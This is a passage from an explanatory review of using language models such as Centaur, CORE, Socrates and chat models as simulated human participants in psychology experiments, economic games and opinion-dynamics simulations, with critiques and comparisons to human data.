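Here X is the layer's input, W is the original matrix of parameters and α sets the strength of the correction. L₁ and L₂ are thin matrices with far fewer parameters than W, and training changes only them. The adapters add 0.15% to the number of parameters. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

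### Predicting the next choice

For the main test, the researchers trained on 90% of the participants and predicted the choices of the other 10%. They compared Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with established cognitive models, each a formula for how people perform one kind of task. They also tested all the models on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows the average penalty per response, so lower is better.

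| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machine game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A penalty of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. Its uncertainty about each choice also correlated more closely with people's response times than the other models' uncertainty did.

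The game with a new story is a planning task that appears with spaceships in Psych-101 and with magic carpets in the test. Logical reasoning was a harder test because the researchers had deliberately kept the whole subject out of the training data.

The comparison with cognitive models somewhat favors Centaur. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists typically fit a model to each person, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur predicts each choice from the person's earlier ones, so it can adapt to their habits. In the three-option game, the cognitive model also used parameters fitted to a two-option game.

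### Does Centaur use the task?

Those habits may account for much of Centaur's lead. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested the task description and the record of earlier choices separately. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the prompt contained nothing about the task, and it did worse on other tasks when they removed the record of earlier choices.

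Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best and changed the prompt in three ways: removing the instructions, removing everything except the person's choices, or replacing the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur's predictions got worse under all three changes. But it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two tasks when it saw only the choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

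The test with the letter J is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the people whose choices Centaur had to predict never received that order, and the rest of the text showed what they did. A good forecaster would ignore the order too. Still, the result suggests that instructions have limited influence on Centaur when the record points another way. This matters little for predicting someone halfway through a slot machine game, but a great deal in a survey experiment, where the wording is the treatment and there may be no earlier choices to go on. In the library experiment, for example, the two groups differ only by a sentence about a playground.

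The shortcut explanation has limits. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and tested them on around 30 experiments. When they kept each person's choices but replaced what the person saw, and the results, with generic text, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and fell below chance, so these models did not rely on choices alone. Liu and Ding may have found a stronger shortcut because they picked the tasks on which Centaur did best, where people's choices may follow the most regular patterns.

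Oh and Gobet also found that small models, with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters, matched their reproduction of Centaur at predicting new participants' choices in familiar experiments. New experiments were much harder to predict. On 18 of them, only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model not trained on human choices.

Centaur carries over to new tasks to some extent. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a larger collection with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks that were not in Centaur's training data, fine-tuning improved the fit to human responses by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). Jian-Qiao Zhu, who co-wrote the shortcut critique, is one of the paper's many authors.

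The team also used Psych-201 to test ordinary models. Base models predicted people better than their instruction-tuned versions in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, so a researcher who replaces an old chatbot with a new one may get a worse simulated participant. Adding a description of the person, including age, gender, nationality and education where available, improved or worsened the fit by at most 0.02.

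### Running an experiment alone

In all of these tests, the model predicts each choice using the person's actual earlier choices, whereas a simulated participant has only its own earlier choices to use.

Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rule that repeats the last choice. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the rates swap after 50 of 100 plays. A person starts on the better machine, notices the change after five plays and switches for good. The rule correctly predicts 98 of the person's next 99 choices, missing only the switch. When it plays by itself, it stays on the first machine for all 100 plays and wins about 50 times, no better than picking at random, while the person wins about 77 times.

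Binz and colleagues ran Centaur by itself on three tasks and reported human-like results on each. One was the horizon task, in which participants first play two slot machines as instructed and then get either one or six free choices. People with six choices explore more, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and showed a similar tendency to try the machine it knew less about. In a planning game, it produced the same mix of strategies as people, with some simulated players planning ahead, some repeating whatever had just been rewarded, and others combining the two.

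The often-quoted figure of 64% comes from the third task. In the original study, volunteers watched players in simple economic games and predicted their moves. They could work out the strategies of human players but struggled when the scientists generated the moves from an equation (The New York Times, 2025). In the volunteers' role, Centaur showed the same strength and weakness, predicting human players correctly 64% of the time and artificial ones 35% of the time. The 64% is Centaur's accuracy on human players in this task, not its overall accuracy, and it matches the typical probability of 64% in the main test only by coincidence.

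Namazova and colleagues got much worse results. In a game where the better slot machine changes halfway, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without Centaur's training came closer to the expected pattern, although Centaur predicted individual choices better. One likely reason for the weak adaptation is that people often repeat their choices, so a model trained to predict the next choice learns to repeat the last one. The benchmark in this game was a standard learning model rather than real people, which weakens the comparison a little.

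The two teams' results on the horizon task, which had a human benchmark, are hard to reconcile. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left and did not improve over successive choices as people do. The results differ partly because the teams measured different things. A simulation can match people's average score while making its good choices at the wrong times. Centaur also made far more errors than people on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data.

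Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and that it could be made to give reaction times of one millisecond, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025). Language models can recall so many digits because the whole list stays in the prompt, where they can look back at it instead of holding it in memory. Predicting choices in other experiments does not require Centaur to acquire a human memory limit.

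Results from earlier sections support the same conclusion. Peng and colleagues' twins did worse when run on Centaur than on GPT-4.1, and Schröder and colleagues found that Centaur's answers to reworded moral scenarios diverged from people's. Before using Centaur as a simulated participant, researchers should check that it reproduces the effect under study when it runs by itself.

### Explaining how people think

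Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, praise Psych-101 as a resource but argue that Centaur has not faced severe tests, lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, and would offer no clear theoretical insight even if it behaved like a person. Bowers gives the example of an analogue clock and a digital one, which can show the same time even though studying one would not reveal how the other works.

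Pirolli (2025) notes in *Not Even Wrong* that Binz and colleagues called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition in their 2024 preprint but toned down the claim in the version published in *Nature*. In the *Nature* paper, they describe turning the model into a theory as the next step.

The Centaur paper offers brain data as a sign that the model had become more humanlike internally. It uses the models' internal states to predict activity in each brain region for 94 people who had played the planning game in a scanner, and Centaur's states gave better predictions than Llama's. In a second dataset, where five people read sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation with brain activity by only 0.007.

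Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that language models with no training on the planning game could match brain activity about as well as Centaur. When given some background information about the game, such models also fit people's choices almost as well. The brain data is therefore weak evidence that Centaur works as people do. Da Pelo and colleagues call it the "ascription fallacy" to infer a human-like mechanism from human-like output.

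The best case for Centaur's scientific value is an example in which it helped researchers explain people's choices. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product positively. Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule predicted choices better than the existing explanations did, but worse than Centaur.

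The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule got wrong. In these cases, people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. The researchers therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average:

score = σ × (ratings weighted 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ by reliability) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third like product B. A scores 1 for any σ, and B scores 2 − 1.25σ. The original rule always predicts B, but the new formula predicts that a person with σ above 0.8 will tend to choose A. The new formula fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

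In this example the formula is the explanation, and Centaur showed how much of people's behaviour was still unexplained. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models in the same way, to estimate how predictable people are. They warn that the estimate is trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

A newer model tries to build the explanation in. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, do not answer Centaur's critics point by point, but their model, CORE, addresses several of the objections. It has 452,608 parameters, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur. It reads the text of a session as a sequence of speech sounds and passes it through six layers of memory, each of which stores only what it failed to predict. Roughly,

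new memory = old memory × fading + learning rate × (input − what the memory predicted)

The fading and the learning rate both depend on the context. On 597,873 choices from sessions held out of training, CORE's average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.65 for Centaur. Part of that lead comes from the training data, since CORE was trained on other sessions of the same experiments in Psych-201, while Centaur was trained only on Psych-101.

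Binz and Schulz also ran CORE by itself and repeated the original analyses on its choices. It reproduced 50 of the 67 effects that they could confirm in the human data. This is a stricter test than the three tasks in the *Nature* paper, though the model had been trained on all the experiments. CORE reproduced all 11 effects on exploration but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgement, because it has no information about the world beyond the transcripts.

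They then removed parts of the model one at a time. It reproduced 42 effects without fading, and only 22 with one layer of memory instead of six. This can help psychologists learn which mechanisms matter for which behaviour. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that "CORE's principles are interpretable, but its computations are not."

### Socrates: the same method for survey experiments

Slot machine games are very different from the questions that pollsters and town councils ask. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) narrows this gap. Its training data includes 63 studies from Cui and colleagues' collection of scenario experiments, with 15 other studies kept back for testing.

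Kolluri and colleagues had already built a larger dataset for the social sciences, SocSci210, from an archive of survey experiments on representative samples. An AI agent converted each study into records containing a description of the participant, the text they read, the question and their answer. The dataset contains 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, and they trained their Socrates models on it.

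Fine-tuning brought the best model's answers 26% closer to the human distribution on studies that were not in its training data. The fine-tuned model's answers were also 13% closer than those of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

The gains were larger when the model had been trained on part of the same experiment. Training on some of a study's conditions improved predictions for its other conditions by 71%, and training on some of its questions improved predictions for the others by 49%. These tasks are easier. If the council surveyed residents about three of its five messages and trained a model on the answers, the training data would already show how this town tends to answer the question, and the model would only have to predict the effect of new wording. The 71% is the relevant figure for adding conditions to an experiment already under way, while the 26% applies to a new experiment with no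 human answers yet.

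## Playing economic games

In an economic game, a rule turns the choices of all the players into points or money, so each player's payoff depends on what the others do, unlike in the slot machine tasks common in Centaur's training data. Games are a good test of simulated participants because their payoffs define the rational choice. Economists usually take this to be the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. They have also spent decades recording how people depart from it, so a researcher can see how a simulation goes wrong, for instance by being more rational or more generous than people.

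### Cooperation in 121 games

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, used games in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T points and the cooperator gets S. T is a whole number from 5 to 15 and S is a whole number from 0 to 10, which makes 121 games. The game with T = 15 and S = 0 is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player gets more points by defecting whatever the other does, yet both get more if both cooperate than if both defect.

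The human benchmark comes from more than 500 people who played these games at a festival in Barcelona in 2014 and cooperated 48% of the time. Perfectly rational players would have cooperated 50% of the time, but in different games. When T is 9 and S is 6, for example, a rational player cooperates, because that earns 10 instead of 9 against a cooperator and 6 instead of 5 against a defector. But someone who cooperates with a defector earns less than the defector, 6 against 9. The largest group of players, 30%, avoided this by cooperating only when S was at least as large as T.

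The researchers had three small open-weight models play each game 20 times without personas. The correlations here are across the 121 games.

| | Cooperation rate | Correlation with people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Llama came closest to people, with an average squared error of 0.031 in its cooperation rates. Qwen followed the equilibrium and correlated with people about as well as the equilibrium did. Its cooperation rates were somewhat closer to people's than the equilibrium's were, with an error of 0.065 compared with 0.096. Mistral matched neither people nor the equilibrium.

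When the researchers asked Llama for a one-letter reply, its choices looked almost random. It reproduced the human pattern only after they guided it through reasoning steps and used Qwen to discard replies with faulty logic. They also rewrote the instructions several times. Because the human results were already available, some of the match may come from this tuning, although the same procedure did not make Qwen or Mistral behave like people.

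A fairer test is to predict games that nobody has played. Cera Palatsi and colleagues let S and T each run from 0 to 20, which added 320 games. Llama cooperated a lot when S was at least as large as T, and much less when T was larger than both S and 10. This differs from the rational prediction. In a new game with T = 18 and S = 15, for example, the equilibrium probability of cooperating is

(S − 5) ÷ [(S − 5) + (T − 10)] = 10 ÷ 18, or 56%

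whereas Llama's pattern implies that people would mostly defect. The researchers preregistered a human experiment that could decide between the two predictions, but their paper reports no human results for the new games.

Evidence suggests that Llama's match does not extend to repeated play. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five small models, including the same versions of Llama and Qwen, over 100 rounds. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time. None of the five matched the human rate.

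Other studies of repeated games contradict one another. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, describe one in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave partners who defected up to 30% of the time, and another in which models defected permanently after a betrayal. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of such comparisons, finds the direction of the errors "strikingly consistent", with models fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people. But in a prisoner's dilemma the equilibrium is to defect, so being too cooperative and being too close to the equilibrium are opposite errors. Researchers who want to correct for the error need to find out which one their model makes.

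### Sharing money in six societies

Two other games measure generosity. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, which Aher and colleagues also simulated, the second player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing, and a purely selfish responder accepts any positive offer. Most people depart from this selfish behavior, by an amount that varies between societies.

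González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, tried to reproduce that variation with "synthetic cultural agents" for six small-scale societies in Africa and South America. A program searched the web for information on each society, and GPT-4 turned the results into a profile of its economy, kinship and values. GPT-3.5 then answered yes or no to each split, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, as a representative member of the society. The stake was a day's wage, as in field experiments, and the researchers repeated each question 100 times.

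Some of the differences fit what anthropologists have observed. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon cooperate mainly within families, and their synthetic counterpart agreed to give nothing in 20 of 100 tries. The figure for the Aché of Paraguay, who share meat equally among households, was 3.

However, the synthetic agents rejected offers far more often than people did in field experiments, where Aché and Tsimané responders rejected none and the Machiguenga and Orma rejected fewer than 5%. Most of the agents also favoured offering 60% of the money, more than the usual human offer. Without a profile, GPT-3.5 refused almost every offer of half or less, so the profiles may not have moved it far enough from a very demanding idea of fairness. González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the profiles might instead reflect how these societies have changed as they became more involved in markets.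 Testing this would require new fieldwork.

The statistics also have limits. A hundred answers to one profile simulate one person answering a hundred times, so they are not a sample of a hundred people. A significant difference between two societies shows that the profiles changed the model's answers, but not that the answers match how people in those societies play. The model may also have seen the field studies' results in training, because the studies are well known.

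Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, propose using such agents for pilot data, to decide which cultures are worth the cost of a visit. The order of the societies might be useful for this, but the rejection rates would mislead anyone planning an ultimatum game with the Tsimané.

### Guessing what others will guess

In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is 33. If everyone works this out and picks 33, the best choice is 22. Continuing the reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium, but most people stop after a step or two.

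In *Shall We Team Up* (2024), GPT-4 played all 24 participants in 15 runs of the game. Wu and colleagues report that its choices peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's do (66 is two-thirds of the highest possible number). But it rarely chose the numbers between the peaks, which people choose quite often.

Whether this matters depends on the research question. Suppose that 20% of people choose each of the three peaks and the other 40% scatter evenly around them, while the simulated players divide equally among the peaks. Both groups average about 50, so the winning number is the same, but the total variation distance is 0.4. A researcher studying how people reason would wrongly conclude from the simulation that everyone thinks in discrete steps.

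The beauty contest is also famous. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) found in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* that models could recite the instructions of classic games perfectly but not those of the less familiar 11–20 game, so they used that game for their tests. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels, but 19 is the best reply to 20, 18 is the best reply to 19, and so on. In the original experiment, 32% of people chose 17 and 30% chose 18.

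Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models in early 2024. Most of the models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, nearly always chose 19 or 20, as if they reasoned one or two fewer steps than people do. GPT-3.5 erred in the other direction, and its answers varied more than people's. Prompting GPT-4 in Chinese instead of English made its reasoning shallower, although the rules were the same.

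The models also failed to reproduce how people respond to a change in the rules. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. This makes 20 more attractive, and the share of people choosing 19 rose from 12% to 47%. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers. Step-by-step reasoning and examples of human answers did not produce a human-like distribution, and neither did Centaur. Only a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the published human results matched them, and the researchers think it had merely learned to copy those results.

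### Choosing prompts that work in other games

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, started from the same game. Left to itself, GPT-4o chose 19 in 87% of runs. It is easy to find prompts that fix this. Ten prompts of the form "You always pick 17", mixed in the right proportions, reproduce the human answers exactly. They are useless as soon as the numbers in the game change. Manning and Horton therefore choose prompts on one game and test them on others:

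1. Write candidate prompts based on a theory of the behaviour. For the 11–20 game, the theory is that people differ in how many steps ahead they think, so one prompt reads "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker."
2. Give each prompt a weight, so that the mixture of simulated answers comes as close as possible to the human answers in one game.
3. Check the mixture on related games with known human results, and reject it if it does no better than the model without special prompts.
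4. Define a large family of new games, draw some at random, and have people and agents play them.

The second step minimises

distance(human answers, Σ weight × answers from that prompt)

where the weights add up to 1. The prompt quoted above received a weight of 47%, and one for people who think anywhere from zero to five steps ahead received 34%. The distance here is the absolute difference between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of answers at or below each number. To report how well the mixture fitted, Manning and Horton used a different measure, KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was 2.7 for plain GPT-4o and 0.3 for the mixture.

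The third step separated good prompts from bad ones. On two variants of the game, the mixture reduced the KL divergence from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28. The prompts that always pick a given number fit the original game exactly, with a KL divergence of 0, but did worse than plain GPT-4o on both variants. Prompts naming historical figures did not fit even the original game well, though the procedure put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar.

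For the final test, Manning and Horton varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for earning points, which gave 883,320 different games. They drew 1,500 of these and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. They scored each method by the probability it had given to the choices people made. To avoid probabilities of zero, they assumed 20% random play for every method except the cognitive hierarchy model, a standard theory of how many steps people think ahead, which already includes random players.

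| Compared with | Probability the chosen prompts gave to human choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special prompts | 1.54 times as high |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 times as high |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times as high |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.22 times as high |

So where plain GPT-4o gave a human choice a probability of 10%, the chosen prompts typically gave it about 15%. Assuming that people choose at random (the last row) was about 1.26 times as good as plain GPT-4o (1.54 / 1.22), and it also beat both theories. The scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which favors a method that spreads its probability evenly. Still, a researcher who ran these games on GPT-4o without tuning it would have predicted people's choices better by assuming they were random.

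The most likely option under the chosen prompts matched what people picked 24% of the time, compared with about 9% for a random guess. Because Manning and Horton drew the games at random from a family of 883,320, their estimates apply to the whole family but not to games outside it. A researcher therefore has to define the family broadly enough to include the situation they care about. Manning and Horton both have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company that makes software for such simulations.

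### Supply chains and markets

Most of the games so far involve a single decision. In the Beer Distribution Game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order stock from the next firm up the chain over many rounds. Unsold stock and unfilled orders both cost money. Small changes in customer demand tend to grow into larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

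Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, had DeepSeek and GPT models play all four roles for 20 rounds, and repeated each set-up 32 times. The agents reproduced the bullwhip effect. A simple formula that follows recent demand did not produce a significant effect, so the amplification comes from the agents' decisions and not just from the delays in the game. But the swings were much smaller than in two human studies, at least on average:

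| Players | Mean order variance | Median order variance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23.1 |
| People, UTD study | 8,434 | 20.5 |
| People, UW–Madison study | 1,148 | 30.9 |

The medians are similar, so the models match a typical player fairly well. The means differ because some people order wildly. A variance of 8,434 is a standard deviation of about 92 units, in a game where customers never want more than eight units per round. The models produced no such players, although in a real supply chain such players do the most damage.

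Letting players see each other's stock significantly reduced the variance in all four of the all-model teams that Jiang and colleagues tested, but in only one of the two human studies. They suggest that a treatment's effect may show more clearly in models than in people. But results that vary little can also produce false positives, as in the scenario experiments discussed earlier.

Simulated traders also keep prices closer to an asset's true value than people do. Henning and Camerer describe a market in which people trade an asset with a constant true value of 14. Prices often climb to about three times that value and then crash. When the researchers gave six language models the same instructions, the models mostly traded close to the true value, and none produced a bubble and crash of human size. These agents would therefore be a poor test of a rule meant to prevent bubbles, since they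 don't produce human-sized bubbles even without the rule.

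## Simulating groups and societies

Most of social life lacks the fixed rules that turn each choice in a market or a supply chain into a gain or a loss. Simulations of it let agents talk, read one another's posts and change their minds. Researchers use these simulations partly because experiments within human social networks are difficult to run, according to *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026).

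Smallville, the simulated town from 2023 described in the first section, had 25 agents that remembered their experiences, made plans and organised events. "Believable" in that study meant that an agent's interview answers sounded right for its character. Smallville did not represent a real town, so nobody could check whether news spread through it as it would among people.

### How an agent society runs

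A much larger simulation shows the usual steps. Kwok (2025), in *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over*, describes how Shirani and Bayati at Stanford used 20,000 agents to rerun a famous experiment on voter turnout:

1. Profiles. Each agent received one person's details from US Census data, such as age, job and marital status. A language model added interests, a political stance and a tendency to vote.
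2. Network. The researchers placed the agents at random on a real network of Twitter users, which determined whose posts each agent saw.
3. Turns. Each of 30 rounds stood for a day before the election. In every round, the model decided what each agent did, such as writing a post, following someone or changing its intention to vote.
4. Intervention. In some runs, every agent saw a plain reminder to vote. In others, every agent saw a message that mentioned social connections, or no message at all.
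5. Outcome. The researchers compared turnout across the runs.

Agents also need a memory. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to put an agent's past into each new prompt. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compares a cumulative memory, which adds each event to a growing list, with a reflective memory, which is a short summary that the model keeps updating. The choice made little difference to the main results.

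### The averaging model

Long before language models, researchers simulated changes of opinion with equations. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, review this work, much of it by physicists interested in how many local interactions produce regularities across a whole society. The simplest equation is the DeGroot model, in which everyone moves part of the way towards the people they listen to:

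new opinion = old opinion + ε × (average opinion of neighbours − old opinion)

Here ε is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose three residents use a scale from 1 to 5 to rate the plan to close the library on Sundays, and ε is 0.5. Ana listens to Cleo, Ben listens to Ana, and Cleo listens to Ben.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Round 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
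| Round 2 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Round 3 | 2.88 | 2.75 | 2.38 | 0.5 |

The gap halves each round, and all three end up at 2.67, the average of their starting opinions. Nobody can go below 1 or above 5, because an average always lies between the numbers that go into it.

Real groups often stay divided. The Friedkin–Johnsen model allows for this by tying people to their starting opinions:

new opinion = λ × (result of the DeGroot formula) + (1 − λ) × starting opinion

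With λ at 0.5, Ana and Ben settle at 2 and Cleo at 4. This model also keeps everyone within the starting range, but groups of language models do not always stay within it.

### Drifting towards the model's own answer

Chuang and colleagues gave each of ten GPT-3.5 agents a name, a job, a political leaning and a starting opinion from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). At each of 100 steps, the program picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet about a claim, the other reacted to the tweet, and a separate model converted the reaction into a number on the same scale. The 15 topics all had a known answer, such as whether global warming is a government conspiracy.

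Opinions started evenly spread, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. When the claim was false, the average fell to −1.33 and the standard deviation to 0.60. When it was true, the average rose to 0.52 and the standard deviation fell to 0.66. If the simulated participants had simply averaged their opinions, both groups would have stayed near 0. GPT-4 and Vicuna, an open-weight model, showed similar trends.

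In one run, all ten agents began strongly convinced that global warming is a hoax. Averaging one another's opinions could not have moved them, because they already agreed, yet they ended at −1.3, on the side of the scientific consensus. Agents that gave their opinion ten times without hearing from anyone also drifted towards the accurate answer. Much of the apparent persuasion is therefore the model returning to its default.

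The agents stayed divided only when the prompt gave them confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. The strong version of the prompt included the words "will completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs". With that prompt, the final standard deviation of the agents' opinions was 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones, about the same as at the start.

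Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, turn the idea of a default into a formula. They add a pull towards a fixed point, the anchor, which may lie outside the range of opinions that the agents express at the start:

new opinion = old opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β × (anchor − old opinion)

If Ana, Ben and Cleo all start at 1, the middle term is zero. With an anchor at 4 and β at 0.25, they move to 1.75, then to 2.31, and gradually approach 4, although none of them heard an argument for 4.

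To test the formula, Pokharel and Dantu had three agents diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms and reconsider over five rounds, each time seeing one other agent's previous answer. They ran this 30 times per model. In 77% of runs with Llama 3.1 70B, an agent's confidence in the correct disease rose more than 10 percentage points above the highest starting confidence of any agent, which could not happen if agents only averaged their confidences. The same happened in 23% of runs with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

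For Llama, a formula fitted to some runs explained 44% of the variation in round-by-round changes in a new run, compared with about 5% for averaging. For gpt-oss, predictions with the anchor were worse than those from averaging. The result therefore rests mainly on one model and one medical task, as Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge. An anchor also need not be accurate. Llama moved the most but ended with the right diagnosis least often, in 43% of runs.

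### One network, two models

Starnini and colleagues describe an opinion as a subjective view, but questions about climate change and medical diagnosis have correct answers. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced, a question without a correct answer. Each of the 100 agents started at one of the two extremes of a seven-point scale, and they debated in pairs for 100 rounds. An agent moved one step toward its partner's position if it accepted the partner's argument, and one step away if it rejected it.

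The researchers varied homophily, the tendency to connect with similar others. At 0, agents were linked only to the opposing camp, and at 1 only to their own. They also varied the share of agents in the camp that agreed the ship was the same (50%, 30% or 10%), and ran each combination ten times.

Agents running on Llama 3.2 3B shifted towards agreement. Even when 90 of the 100 agents started out strongly disagreeing, "agree" became the most common answer if agents had links only to the opposing camp. When agents had links only within their own camp, the 90 mostly kept their original position. Agents running on Gemma 3 4B barely changed their answers, however their links were divided within and between camps. A researcher's conclusion about whether contact between camps changes minds would therefore depend on which model they used.

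Gemma agents did change their opinions once the prompt included the distribution of their neighbours' opinions. With a 30% minority and little homophily, most of the population then came to agree. Most people have a rough idea of what their friends think, so including this information is reasonable, but the simulation would have produced a very different result without it.

### How much of the loss comes from talking

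Measuring how much agents influence one another requires knowing what the same agents would have done alone. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) paired every group run with a solo run of the same agents, in which each agent saw only its own earlier replies. The 25 agents, running on one of three small open-weight models from 2024, discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or the political direction of a country for ten rounds.

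Fadel and colleagues measured the spread of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, using the variance (the square of the standard deviation). In the small-world network, each agent reads about six others, mostly near neighbours. The last network has two communities with few links between them.

| | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 10 | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% |
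| Everyone reads everyone | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% |
| Small world | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two communities | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% |

Groups ended up less varied than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 comparisons. Without the solo runs, a researcher would have attributed the whole 86% loss of variety to conversation, although the agents lost about half that much alone. Some of the solo loss may come from the instructions, because only the first-round prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion. Simulated people are also too alike before they interact, which is the subject of the next section.

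Each group started with equal numbers on both sides, so averaging would have brought them close to neutral. Instead, in 53 of the 108 runs every agent that still held a position ended up on the same side, and in 21 of those the whole group finished at one extreme. This happened although 13 of the 25 agents were instructed to show mild confirmation bias. Keeping agents apart may take the strong version of that instruction, which Chuang and colleagues used.

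Fadel and colleagues tried three ways of slowing the loss of variety. The most successful hid the names attached to arguments, merged near-duplicates and repeated the arguments of a side that had almost vanished. It also let an agent change its mind only if it moved the same way with the arguments in either order. This kept more variety than the baseline in 84 of 108 runs, and the final variance was 0.226, compared with 0.113 for the baseline. But it mostly just delayed the loss: groups lost half of their variety by roughly the fourth round instead of the third. Most of the loss happens by the second round, so it is safer to record agents' opinions before they read one another's.

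### Comparisons with real groups

None of the four studies above compared its agents with groups of people, and Fadel and colleagues state that their findings do not apply to people. Two other projects have a human benchmark, but neither directly tests opinion change in a simulated society.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents into the same groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs saw the same abstract shape, and each partner described it in one sentence. Pairs earned more when their sentences were more similar, so groups gradually developed a shared description. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity of the final sentences.

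| Share of agents in the group | Consensus |
|---|---|
| 0% (people only) | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
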